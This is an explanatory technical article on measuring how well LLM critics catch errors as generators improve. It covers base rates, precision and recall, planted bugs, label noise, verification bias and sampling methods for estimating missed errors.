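# Evaluating AI critics when the models they check rarely make errors

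## Critics, planted errors and what changes when the generator improves

A critic is a language model that checks the work of another model, the generator, for errors. It either describes the errors in written comments or only labels the work right or wrong. Some papers call the critic a verifier or a reviewer.

People build critics because careful checking is slow and expensive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, paid raters compare a model's answers and their judgements steer its training. If the raters overlook an error, the training may reward it. OpenAI announced a critic called CriticGPT in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), and said that ChatGPT's mistakes become more subtle as it improves, which makes the raters' job harder. Critics are now also used in everyday engineering. In *A Practical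 Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a later OpenAI reviewer that by October 2025 handled more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed code changes) a day. They considered CriticGPT unsuitable for deployment, and they prioritised avoiding false alarms over catching every error.

OpenAI's own example shows what a critic does. The task was to write a Python function that opens a file but refuses anything outside the directory `/safedir`. Shortened, ChatGPT's answer came to this:

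```python
def get_file_object(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise FileAccessError(path)
    return open(full)
```

The third line compares strings when it should compare directories. The path `/safedir-old/passwords.txt` begins with `/safedir`, so the function opens that file too. In a comment on this line, CriticGPT warned that symbolic links or similar directory names would defeat the check and recommended a safer library function.

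*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the technical paper on CriticGPT, includes a fuller version in which the critic also complained that the function opens files only for reading, though the task never mentioned writing. A nitpick is a report that is true but too trivial to act on, while a hallucinated flaw is a report of an error that does not exist. McAleese and colleagues concede that CriticGPT produced at least one hallucinated flaw on another sample, a short encryption program.

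To score a critic, an evaluator has to know which outputs are faulty. Suppose a generator produces 10,000 outputs and 1,000 of them contain at least one error serious enough to count. That share, 10%, is the base rate. A critic then reads all 10,000:

| | Critic reports the error | Critic reports no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct outputs | 450 (false alarms) | 8,550 | 9,000 |
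| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of faulty outputs in which the critic reports the actual error (800 of 1,000, or 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs in which it reports an error anyway (450 of 9,000, or 5%). Precision is the share of the critic's reports that are right (800 of 1,250, or 64%). Recall and the false-alarm rate each use one row of the table, while precision combines both. Precision is what a developer experiences, because the developer sees the critic's comments without knowing which outputs are faulty.

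A critic can comment on a faulty output and still name the wrong error, a complication the table does not show. That should count as a miss, because a comment about variable names does not help fix a security hole. Studies that collect only verdicts count any rejection of a faulty output as a catch, which can overstate recall.

### How planted errors came into critic work

Measuring recall requires knowing where the errors are, and in ordinary model output nobody does. One way around this is to plant errors, which means inserting them on purpose and recording them. Errors that the generator makes by itself in ordinary work are called natural errors.

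The use of planted flaws is a little older than CriticGPT. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw and to record the "intended critique". Labelers who saw a model's critiques found the intended critique 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labelers without help. That study used planted flaws to test whether critiques helped people, while McAleese and colleagues made them the main source of training data.

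In a procedure OpenAI called tampering, a contractor edited a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had just caught it in code review. The contractor was also supposed to run a critic on the code and check that it missed the new bug in at least one of three samples. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but working against a live critic still made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for the research team and for the critics. The team updated the contractors' critic twice during data collection, so much of the data was adversarial to ChatGPT and much of it to an early CriticGPT. The same contractor then compared four critiques of the tampered code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own bug description, and rated whether each included the planted bug.

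A planted bug is of little use if the code looks edited, so the team trained classifiers to tell tampered code from untampered code. Small classifiers struggled, which is reassuring. Larger ones did steadily better, which is harder to interpret because they may be detecting traces of the edit or simply finding the bug.

Unedited answers would have been cheaper to collect. McAleese and colleagues gave four reasons for not relying on them:

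- Raters' preferences between critiques depend partly on style, so preference rates may overstate how good a critic is.
- Raters may struggle to verify a critique that makes an obscure claim.
- Raters may also fail to notice an important problem that the critique left out.
- Many answers contain no severe issue, which makes them less valuable for improving a critic.

Giving raters a written description of the bug solves most of this, because they only have to check whether the critique found it. Raters agreed much more on that question than on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Critics trained without any tampered code did far worse on both inserted and natural bugs, although the team used GPT-4 instead of human raters for that comparison. The shortage of severe issues is the reason for inserting bugs that grows more important with each release. It was an inconvenience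 with the ChatGPT of 2024, and it becomes the main obstacle when the generator rarely makes errors.

The paper has two test sets, both drawn from answers in OpenAI's RLHF pipeline that were at least half Python. Human Inserted Bugs is a portion of the tampered code that the team held back from training. Human Detected Bugs consists of answers that a rater scored low and identified a clear issue in during ordinary ChatGPT labelling. The detected bugs are closer to the model's real errors, but they are easier to spot and less severe than the inserted bugs, which the authors say come from a different distribution.

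Neither set is a fair sample of ChatGPT's errors. People invented the inserted bugs, and someone had already caught all the detected bugs. Both sets therefore leave out natural errors subtle enough to get past the first rater. OpenAI found some of these by running CriticGPT on answers that a rater had called "flawless". The choice of planted errors also affected what CriticGPT reported. Before the team added a search step that lengthened its critiques, it had learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. A critic trained this way can score well on planted errors and still miss natural ones.

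### The same critic at three base rates

Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Out of *N* outputs, *Nb* are faulty and the critic correctly reports *Nbr* of them. The other *N*(1 − *b*) are correct, and the critic raises a false alarm on *N*(1 − *b*)*f*. Precision is the first count of reports divided by the sum of both, and *N* cancels:

precision = *b r* / (*b r* + (1 − *b*) *f*)

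Now take three successive generators, with faults in 30%, 10% and 1% of their outputs, and check each with the critic from the table above, so that *r* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05 throughout. Per 10,000 outputs:

| Base rate | Faulty outputs | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 2,400 | 600 | 350 | 87% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 450 | 64% |
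| 1% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |

The critic has not changed, but the share of its reports that are wrong rises from about one in eight with the first generator to about six in seven with the third. False alarms rise only from 350 to 495, so precision falls mainly because there are far fewer correct reports. At 100,000 outputs a day, roughly the volume that Trębacz and colleagues describe, developers using the third generator would get 5,750 reports a day, of which 800 would be right.

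A report from this critic multiplies the odds that an output is faulty by *r*/*f*, which is 16, whichever generator wrote it. Starting odds of 3 to 7 become 48 to 7, which is 87% precision, but starting odds of 1 to 99 become only 16 to 99, which is 14%. To restore 87% precision at a 1% base rate with recall unchanged, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.12%. Perfect recall with the false-alarm rate still at 5% would raise precision only from 14% to 17%.

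The same problem arose in computer security long before language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) analysed software that scans logs for break-ins, assuming a million log records a day, of which 20 belonged to an intrusion. Even if the software caught all 20, its false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor, and expected that the person on duty would soon learn to ignore the alarms. His base rate was 500 times lower than the 1% in the example here, so critics are not yet in that position, but they are moving towards it.

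The example optimistically assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same when the generator changes. Medical testing makes the same assumption when a test is used in a new population. According to *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, a methods paper on diagnostic tests, the assumption holds only if disease status is the one variable that affects the result. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* adds the practical conditions that the reference standard be the same and that the settings and study populations be similar. A new generator is a new population, and it often needs a new reference standard too. The fall from 87% to 14% therefore reflects only the change in the base rate, and the real fall could be larger.

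### What a better generator changes

Saunders and colleagues saw early signs of this in 2022. They trained models of several sizes to summarise texts and to criticise summaries, and then asked people to look for flaws in each model's output. The share of summaries in which people found nothing to criticise rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest, partly because the stronger models wrote better summaries. But even among summaries in which a person had found a flaw, those from larger models were harder for a model to criticise helpfully. In these experiments the critics improved with size faster than the summaries got harder to criticise, though Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect this to hold in general.

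So "the generator got better" covers several changes, and they affect an evaluation in different ways.

*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, got 57% right, and GPT-6.1-Sol, released in September 2026, got all of them right. Someone collecting natural errors to test a critic would have had 32 wrong answers from the older model and none from the newer one. A critic that reads derivations has more errors to find than one that only checks results. When Liu and colleagues used a model to judge whether each correct answer followed from the working above it, an average of 7.2% did not, though several of the strongest models had almost no such failures.

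In the same study, weaker models mostly failed by applying the wrong physics. Stronger models usually got the physics right but then made a calculation error, substituted a familiar textbook result, or answered a different question from the one asked. Kimi-K3, for instance, derived the correct expression for a conserved charge and then rescaled it to match the conventional form, which the problem had ruled out. A critic that had learned to look for bad physics would find nothing wrong in that solution until the last step.

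The kinds of error also depend on the model and the tools it has. In *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark on reproducing and extending physics research, incomplete derivations or conclusions account for 20 of the 31 parts that a GPT model got wrong, while calculation errors account for 29 of the 47 that a GLM model got wrong. Across 209 pairs of answers, access to tools cut calculation errors from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors changed little, from 70 to 75. Conceptual errors therefore became a larger share of the remaining errors, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues saw as models got stronger. An evaluator cannot infer the new mix of errors just from knowing that a model has improved, and has to examine the errors themselves. The new errors are also likely to be harder for a critic to catch, judging by the results in *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *Hard2Verify*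 (2025).

Reference labels become harder to get right as the generator improves. A reference label is the judgement of correct or faulty against which the evaluator scores the critic, and it usually comes from a human expert or an answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. The best agent, built on GPT-6-Astra, reached 98%. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any one physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the problems, so few people could check such work unaided. After the final runs, they found two problems with incompletely specified conventions. Their grading key allows for the conventions that the agents chose, but they warn that other ambiguities may remain undetected. An undetected ambiguity can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

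Label errors of this sort do little harm while the generator is weak. Suppose the answer key wrongly marks 1% of correct outputs as faulty. At a 30% base rate, 10,000 outputs would include 70 false faults and 3,000 real ones, so a perfect critic would appear to have a recall of about 98%. At a 1% base rate, there would be 99 false faults and 100 real ones, and the same critic would appear to miss about half of the faults.

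## Estimating how often the new generator makes errors

Before testing a critic on a new generator, an evaluator needs to know roughly how often that generator makes errors. This base rate determines how many real errors a sample will contain and how accurate the labels have to be. To estimate it, the evaluator defines what counts as an error, draws a random sample of outputs from ordinary use, has people label them, and reports the share that contain errors, with an uncertainty interval.

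### What counts as an error

The definition of an error has to specify how serious a fault must be to count. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, has a workable rule for this. It tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of open-source projects wrote the grading criteria and divided them into blockers and non-blockers. A blocker is a requirement the maintainer would insist on, such as correct behaviour or staying within the scope of the task. Non-blockers cover things like style and readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

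A change can fail a blocker without containing a bug. One task was to route every warning in a C++ project through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The program printed the right text, but the change failed a blocker because, if someone later changed where the function writes, the first line would go to the new destination and the rest would still go to the error stream. This output is faulty under the maintainer's rule but correct if only wrong behaviour counts as an error, so a critic that looks only for bugs would miss it. The critic and the people labelling the sample therefore need the same definition of an error.

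The base rate can vary widely depending on how severe a fault must be to count as an error. In the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the best score on the second version of FrontierCode was 49.1%. Since no change can score above 100%, at least 49.1% of that model's changes must have cleared every blocker. By the same reasoning, at most 49.1% met every criterion. The model's base rate was therefore at most 50.9% if only blocking faults count as errors, and at least 50.9% if any fault counts.

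The evaluator must also choose whether to count errors by final answer, by step in the working, or by whole code change. Suppose a derivation has 20 steps and each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. About 18% of derivations then contain a wrong step, so two studies of the same generator could report error rates of 1% and 18%. Errors in practice are rarely independent. In TheoPhysEval, the set of unpublished physics problems, Chandra and colleagues found that an agent built on the model GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a group of linked problems and carried it through the group, so one wrong step led to several wrong answers.

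The best unit to count is usually whatever the critic's user acts on. A developer accepts or rejects a whole code change, while someone training a model to reason may want to reward each step. The examples here count outputs, so an output with three errors counts as one faulty output.

### Drawing the sample

The sample should come from the generator's actual work, with every output equally likely to be chosen. Benchmarks rarely meet this condition. Chandra and colleagues asked experts they knew for the hardest problems in their areas, so GPT-6-Astra's one failure in 50 describes its performance on those problems. Even if the problems had been a random sample of a larger body of work, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from 0.05% to 10.6%, which includes the error rates of both generators in the running example, 10% and 1%. Chandra and colleagues also ran each agent only once,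 and they warn that another run could give a different score.

A larger sample helps, though less than one might hope when errors are rare. These are the 95% intervals if a sample of 1,000 outputs contains exactly the expected number of faulty ones:

| Base rate | Faulty outputs in 1,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 27% to 33% |
| 10% | 100 | 8% to 12% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |

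The last interval is the narrowest in percentage points, but its upper end is almost four times its lower end. The sample also contains only ten faulty outputs, too few to measure a critic's recall precisely. If a sample of *n* outputs contains no errors, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. So 300 clean outputs rule out error rates above roughly 1%, but not lower ones.

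Labelling is the expensive part because it takes so long. In the CriticGPT study by McAleese and colleagues, contractors paid to review code took a median of about fifty minutes per answer, even though the answers were short. At that pace, 1,000 outputs would take more than 800 hours. The contractors also missed many inserted bugs that the critics caught, sometimes because the contractors did not know the library involved, so a single competent reviewer's judgment is not a safe reference label.

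### Where errors are rare and where they are common

GPT-6-Astra got 49 of 50 research calculations right in TheoPhysEval. On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) it scored 42.8%, and the best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. The TheoPhysEval result is a pass rate and the FrontierCode result is a weighted score, but that difference accounts for only part of the gap.

The tasks differ in how fully they are specified. Chandra and colleagues gave the agents well-posed problems with checkable numerical answers. FrontierCode's prompts are short and informal, and the model has to use the existing code to infer much of what the maintainer wants. In one kind of failure, the prompt points out a bug and the model doesn't fix the same bug in neighbouring code. Cognition attributes much of the remaining difficulty in software work to unstated constraints of this sort.

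The error rate is hard to predict from how advanced the subject is. GPT-6 Astra scores 90.4% on *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems, and well above that on TheoPhysEval's research problems. Its accuracy on *Physics* ranges from 80.4% in optics to 94.1% in atomic physics. The error rate also depends on which problems are selected. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks in the first FrontierCode, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. If the same reasoning setting gave the best score on all three sets, these scores imply an average of about 87% on the 50 easiest tasks.

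A stricter test can also make a generator look worse. Between FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5% and Kimi K3's fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, though neither model had changed. Cognition had added 43% more blocking criteria and chosen tasks whose reference solutions change 89% more lines of code. Because it did both at once, we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

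The evaluator should estimate a separate base rate for each kind of task. Suppose 90% of a generator's work is calculation, with faults in 2% of outputs, and 10% is code changes, with faults in 50%. The overall base rate is 6.8%, which is not close to the rate for either kind. About three quarters of the faulty outputs are code changes, so recall measured on a pooled sample would mostly reflect how well the critic reviews code. To avoid this, the evaluator can sample randomly within each kind of task, then combine the results, weighting each by its share of the traffic.

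### When wrong labels outnumber real errors

Suppose reviewers wrongly mark 1% of correct outputs as faulty and miss no real error. The critic still has a true recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Assume it treats the mislabelled outputs like any other correct ones, and so reports errors in 5% of them. Per 10,000 outputs:

| True base rate | Real faults | Spurious faults | Measured base rate | Measured recall |
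|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 70 | 30.7% | 78% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 90 | 10.9% | 74% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 2.0% | 43% |

With the third generator the critic reports 80 of the 100 real faults and about 5 of the 99 spurious ones, which makes 85 out of 199. The evaluator would conclude that the new generator's errors had become much harder to catch, when in fact the critic was as good as before and the generator was twice as good as it looked. If *e* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewers mark as faulty, and *b*, *r* and *f* are the base rate, recall and false-alarm rate as before, then

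measured recall = (*b r* + (1 − *b*) *e f*) / (*b* + (1 − *b*) *e*)

Measured recall stays within five points of the true 80% if reviewers wrongly mark no more than about 3% of correct outputs as errors when the base rate is 30%. At a 1% base rate, the limit falls to about 0.07%. The assumption about mislabelled outputs may be too simple, because an output that confuses a reviewer could confuse the critic too. That would raise measured recall without the critic catching more real errors.

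Chandra and colleagues at first marked GPT-6-Astra wrong on several problems besides the one it finally failed. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these, all of the model's answers to those problems were right, so most of the apparent errors were errors in the answer key. The remaining failure is also debatable. The problem gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. No agent solved it, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution involves some play on the terms of the question.

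Older and easier benchmarks also contain label errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-checked questions from fifteen benchmarks that many people regarded as solved. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer didn't match the official one. They then corrected bad answers and removed bad questions to produce what they call platinum benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible. One flawed arithmetic problem starts with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. Another states that there are 14 bags and asks how many bags there are, but its official answer was 2. In most of the fifteen benchmarks, label noise accounted for more than half of the models' failures.

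The other failures included real errors. Even after the cleaning, none of the models tested, all available by January 2025, got a perfect score on most of the benchmarks. Several failed a question in which someone stirred coffee with a pen and "it" got full of ink, and the model had to choose whether "it" meant the pen or the coffee. An evaluator who dismisses the last few per cent of failures as noise would discard the natural errors that a critic test needs.

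The method Vendrow and colleagues used suits a low base rate because it concentrates the work on cases where labels and outputs disagree. With the third generator, a closer second check of the 199 outputs marked faulty could remove all 99 spurious faults without reviewers having to reread the other 9,801 outputs. The second check can't find real errors that the first reviewers missed. Vendrow and colleagues note a similar limit in their own work. They never looked at a question if every model agreed with its faulty answer key, so their count of bad questions is a lower bound. The evaluator should therefore also re-check a random sample of the outputs marked correct.

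The grading rule needs to be tested for both accepting wrong outputs and rejecting correct ones. For FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues had each task's author write a deliberately wrong or lazy solution and try to get it accepted, then write a valid solution unlike the reference and see whether the rubric rejected it. When errors are rare, rejecting correct outputs is the greater concern, because there are so many of them that even a slightly rigid rule will wrongly mark many as faulty. Reference solutions also need checking, since even code that maintainers had already merged contained mistakes.

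### What a critic's reports reveal about the base rate

Reading thousands of outputs to find a handful of errors is slow, so evaluators may want the critic to screen them first. McAleese and colleagues took a similar approach with ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". They sampled one CriticGPT critique for each answer in a large, mostly non-code subset of the data. When a critique reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the help of the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

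Neither figure is ChatGPT's base rate. The 24% measures CriticGPT's precision, since it is a share of only the answers CriticGPT flagged, and McAleese and colleagues do not report how many it flagged. Reviewers confirmed problems in 2.4% of the "flawless" answers if CriticGPT flagged a tenth of them, and in 12% if it flagged half. The 6% leaves out problems that both raters overlooked and may include answers that the second rater marked down unfairly. Both figures also exclude every answer in which the first rater found fault.

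With the missing numbers, an evaluator could work out a base rate. The share of all outputs that the critic correctly flags equals the flagged share times precision. It also equals the base rate times recall. Setting the two equal gives

base rate = flagged share × precision / recall

For the third generator, the critic flags 575 of 10,000 outputs, or 5.75%, and 80 of those flags are correct, a precision of 13.9%. Multiplying 5.75% by 0.139 and dividing by a recall of 0.8 gives an estimated error rate of 1%. To measure precision, the evaluator only has to check the 575 flagged outputs, or a random sample of them.

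Recall is harder to measure. It has to come from natural errors that someone found without the critic's help, because a critic's recall on the errors it reported is always 100%. All three quantities must also refer to the same kind of task and use the same definition of an error. Recall on planted errors can be used only if the critic catches natural errors equally often. If it catches 80% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones, the 80 confirmed errors imply a base rate of 2%, but an evaluator who used the planted figure would report 1%. An evaluator with no trustworthy recall figure can still assume 100% recall and report the result, here 0.8%, as a lower bound.

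The flagged share alone can be higher or lower than the true error rate. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity for a method that detects wrong labels in a classifier's training data. In one set of image tests, the method's precision was at least 93%, but it missed some wrong labels, so the flagged share was only 54% to 96% of the true error rate. The critic in the example has precision far below its recall, so its flagged share is almost six times the true error rate. Li and colleagues' method caught 54% of the wrong labels that named a clearly different class but only 28% of those that named a similar one. If critics have the same weakness, using recall measured on obvious errors will underestimate the error rate of a generator that makes subtle ones.

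An evaluator can avoid assuming a recall figure by checking all the flagged outputs and a random sample of the rest. The critic leaves 9,425 of the third generator's outputs unflagged, and 20 of them are faulty, so a sample of 500 would contain about one faulty output. Scaling up from one error in 500 and adding the 80 confirmed faults gives a 95% interval for the batch's error rate of about 0.8% to 1.85%. Simple random sampling of 1,000 outputs gave 0.5% to 1.8% for about the same amount of reading. Using the critic raises the lower limit but barely changes the upper one, because the upper limit depends on errors the critic missed.

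## Measuring recall from the few natural errors that remain

Recall is a share of the faulty outputs, so its margin of error depends on how many faulty outputs the evaluator has. Reading more correct outputs does nothing to narrow it. To know a recall *r* to within a margin *w* either way, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *r*(1 − *r*) / *w*²

faulty outputs. For a recall near 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that comes to 62. If a share *b* of outputs is faulty, the evaluator has to label about *n*/*b* outputs to find them. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, derive the same relationship for classifiers in general: the number of labels grows in proportion to one over the frequency of the rare class.

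| Base rate | Outputs to label | Reviewer hours at 50 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 207 | about 170 |
| 10% | about 620 | about 520 |
| 1% | about 6,200 | about 5,200 |

The fifty-minute figure is the median from the CriticGPT study by McAleese and colleagues. At that pace, the last row would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work. Even 6,200 outputs may be too few, because they contain 62 errors only on average. To be 95% sure of getting at least 62, the evaluator would need about 7,600 outputs. Accepting a margin of 20 points would cut the work to a quarter, but it would then be hard to tell a critic that catches 65% of errors from one that catches 80%.

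The formula breaks down when there are very few errors. Suppose an evaluator labels 500 outputs at a 1% base rate and finds five errors, all of which the critic caught. The formula gives a recall of 100% with no margin of error. An exact calculation puts the lower end of the 95% interval at 48%, because a critic with 48% recall would still catch five out of five about once in forty tries. A sample of 1,000 would typically contain ten errors. If the critic caught all ten, the lower end would rise only to 69%, and if it caught eight, the interval would run from 44% to 97%.

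Lawyers have the same difficulty in lawsuits, where each side has to hand over the relevant documents from a collection that may be too large to read. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that a side's search found. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors and commentators for exaggerating how accurately a sample can measure recall, and warns that 385 or even 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate. A sample of 2,400 outputs at a 1% base rate includes only about 24 faulty ones, so the margin on an 80% recall is 16 points. Samples of 385 and 2,400 probably sound adequate because their margins for a share of *all* documents are 5 and 2 points.

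Reporting accuracy instead of recall would hide how many errors a critic misses. If 1% of outputs contain errors, a critic that approves everything is 99% accurate but catches none of them. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a simple keyword filter for toxic comments that classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones.

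### Sampling the outputs that the critic did not flag

Labelling only the outputs the critic flags is faster than labelling a random sample, but it measures the critic's precision and not its recall. With the third generator, the critic flags 575 of 10,000 outputs, and 80 of those are faulty. Recall also depends on how many of the other 9,425 outputs are faulty, and nobody has read those. Recall is 100% if none are faulty, 80% if 20 are, and 20% if 320 are, and the 575 labels are equally consistent with all three.

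Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no analysis of labels from the flagged set alone can give a useful limit on what a filter missed, so someone has to sample the unflagged items too. They also prove that the labeling required grows with the number of unflagged items divided by the number of misses one wants to rule out. In the example, finding no errors in a sample of about 1,300 unflagged outputs would rule out 20 or more missed errors at 95% confidence. Ruling out ten or more would take a sample of about 2,400.

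Medical researchers call the mistake verification bias. A man usually has a prostate biopsy only if a blood test gives a high reading, so doctors rarely learn about the cancers that the test missed. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an invented screening programme with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found disease |
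|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%. But 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with only 40 of the 400 with normal scans. A correction by Begg and Greenes scales the results for each group up to its full size. Biopsies found disease in 50 of the 75 patients with abnormal scans, which scales to about 67 of the 100. They found it in 5 of the 40 with normal scans, which scales to about 50 of the 400. The corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

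Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review of 112 studies in major medical journals found it in 54% of them.

In legal work, sampling the discarded documents is called elusion testing. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute over a fan worn around the neck, in which the parties agreed to review a random sample of the "null set", meaning the documents that their searches or reviewers had excluded. According to the decision as published by FindLaw, one null set had 590,706 documents, and a sample of 2,397 included two that should have been handed over. That rate is below one in a thousand, but across the whole set it suggests about 490 missed documents, with a 95% interval from about 60 to 1,780. A low rate of misses does not by itself mean high recall, because recall also depends on how many relevant documents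 the searches had found. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example with a 1% base rate, where an audit showing that misses are at most 0.5% of all items guarantees a recall of only 50%.

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 of the 9,425 outputs the critic did not flag and find two errors. Each error found represents about 9.4 errors among the unflagged outputs, so we estimate that the critic missed about 19 errors and has a recall of 80/99, or 81%. The 95% interval for the error rate is 0.024% to 0.72%, or 2 to 68 missed errors, which puts recall roughly between 54% and 97%.

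One error more or less in the sample changes the estimate a lot. With one error it would be 89%, and with three it would be 74%. If the critic missed 20 errors, there is an 11% chance that the sample would contain none of them, in which case the estimate would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their example, where having one missed case instead of two raised the corrected recall from 77% to 87%. They also found it in a published study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer screening, which reported 100% recall after correction. That study had no missed cases, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

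Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that people who evaluate their own system and report only the estimated recall have an incentive to use a small sample, because it is less likely to contain a miss. Small samples also push the estimate up on average. In one of Webber's examples, the true recall was 25% but the estimates averaged 31%. The usual confidence interval, which assumes a symmetrical bell curve, was often too narrow. Webber recommends using the sample to simulate many plausible counts of relevant items in each group, computing recall from each simulation, and reporting the middle 95% of the results.

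Reviewers must check flagged and unflagged outputs equally well. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look better than it is. This can easily happen with critics, because reviewers have the critic's comment to guide them only when they check a flagged output. If a critic catches 80 of 100 errors and unaided reviewers notice only half of the 20 it missed, its recall looks like 89% instead of 80%. The Begg and Greenes correction also assumes that nothing except the test result influenced which outputs got checked. If reviewers picked unflagged outputs that users had complained about, these would contain more errors than the rest, and scaling them up would make recall look too low.

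Sampling the unflagged outputs removes the bias, but it does not save much work. The example used 1,575 labels and turned up two missed errors. A simple random sample of 1,575 from all 10,000 outputs would contain about three missed errors. As with the base rate, most of the uncertainty comes from the missed errors. Saving much work requires a way to tell which of the 9,425 unflagged outputs are more likely to be faulty.

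### Spending labels where errors are likely

Evaluators usually have some hints about this. A code change may be unusually long, a second model may disagree with the answer, or the critic may have been close to raising an objection. Stratified sampling uses such hints to sort outputs into groups and then samples some groups more heavily than others. The procedure that Wei and colleagues tested goes like this:

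1. Train a classifier to score how likely each item is to be a violation, and use it on the items that the filter let through.
2. Divide them into bins of equal size by score.
3. Label a small pilot sample from every bin.
4. Spend the remaining labels mainly on the bins where the pilot labels were most mixed.
5. Estimate the number of violations in each bin separately, and add them up.

If bin *s* contains *N*ₛ outputs and reviewers find *r*ₛ errors among the *n*ₛ they label, then

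missed errors = sum over bins of *N*ₛ × *r*ₛ / *n*ₛ

and recall is the number of confirmed catches divided by catches plus missed errors.

Suppose the unflagged outputs are ranked by a risk score, and 15 of the 20 missed errors fall among the riskiest 1,000 outputs and 5 among the other 8,425. The evaluator labels 400 outputs from the risky group and 600 from the rest. Each error found in the risky group then counts as 2.5 errors, and each error found in the rest counts as about 14. A typical sample contains six errors from the risky group and none from the rest, which gives an estimate of 15 missed errors and a recall of 84%. If reviewers also find one error in the low-risk group, the estimate rises to 29 missed errors and recall drops to 73%. The estimate is still unstable, but the standard error on the number of missed errors falls from about 13 to about 9. Simple random sampling of the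 unflagged outputs would need about 1,750 labels to match this precision.

Wei and colleagues got a similar saving when they simulated the procedure on 1.7 million comments. The best version needed about half as many labels as random sampling. A poor classifier reduces the saving but can't bias the estimate, because people still label a random sample from every bin. But 4.1% of the comments that got past their filter were toxic, whereas only 0.2% of unflagged outputs are faulty in the example here. When the researchers made toxic comments rarer, adding bins stopped helping, because each bin had too few labels to show where most of them were.

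Importance sampling goes further and gives every output its own chance of selection. Let *q*ᵢ be the chance that a single draw picks output *i*. The evaluator makes *n* draws, has reviewers label the outputs drawn, and sets *z*ᵢ to 1 if the output contains an error the critic missed and to 0 otherwise. Then

missed errors = (1/*n*) × sum over the draws of *z*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ

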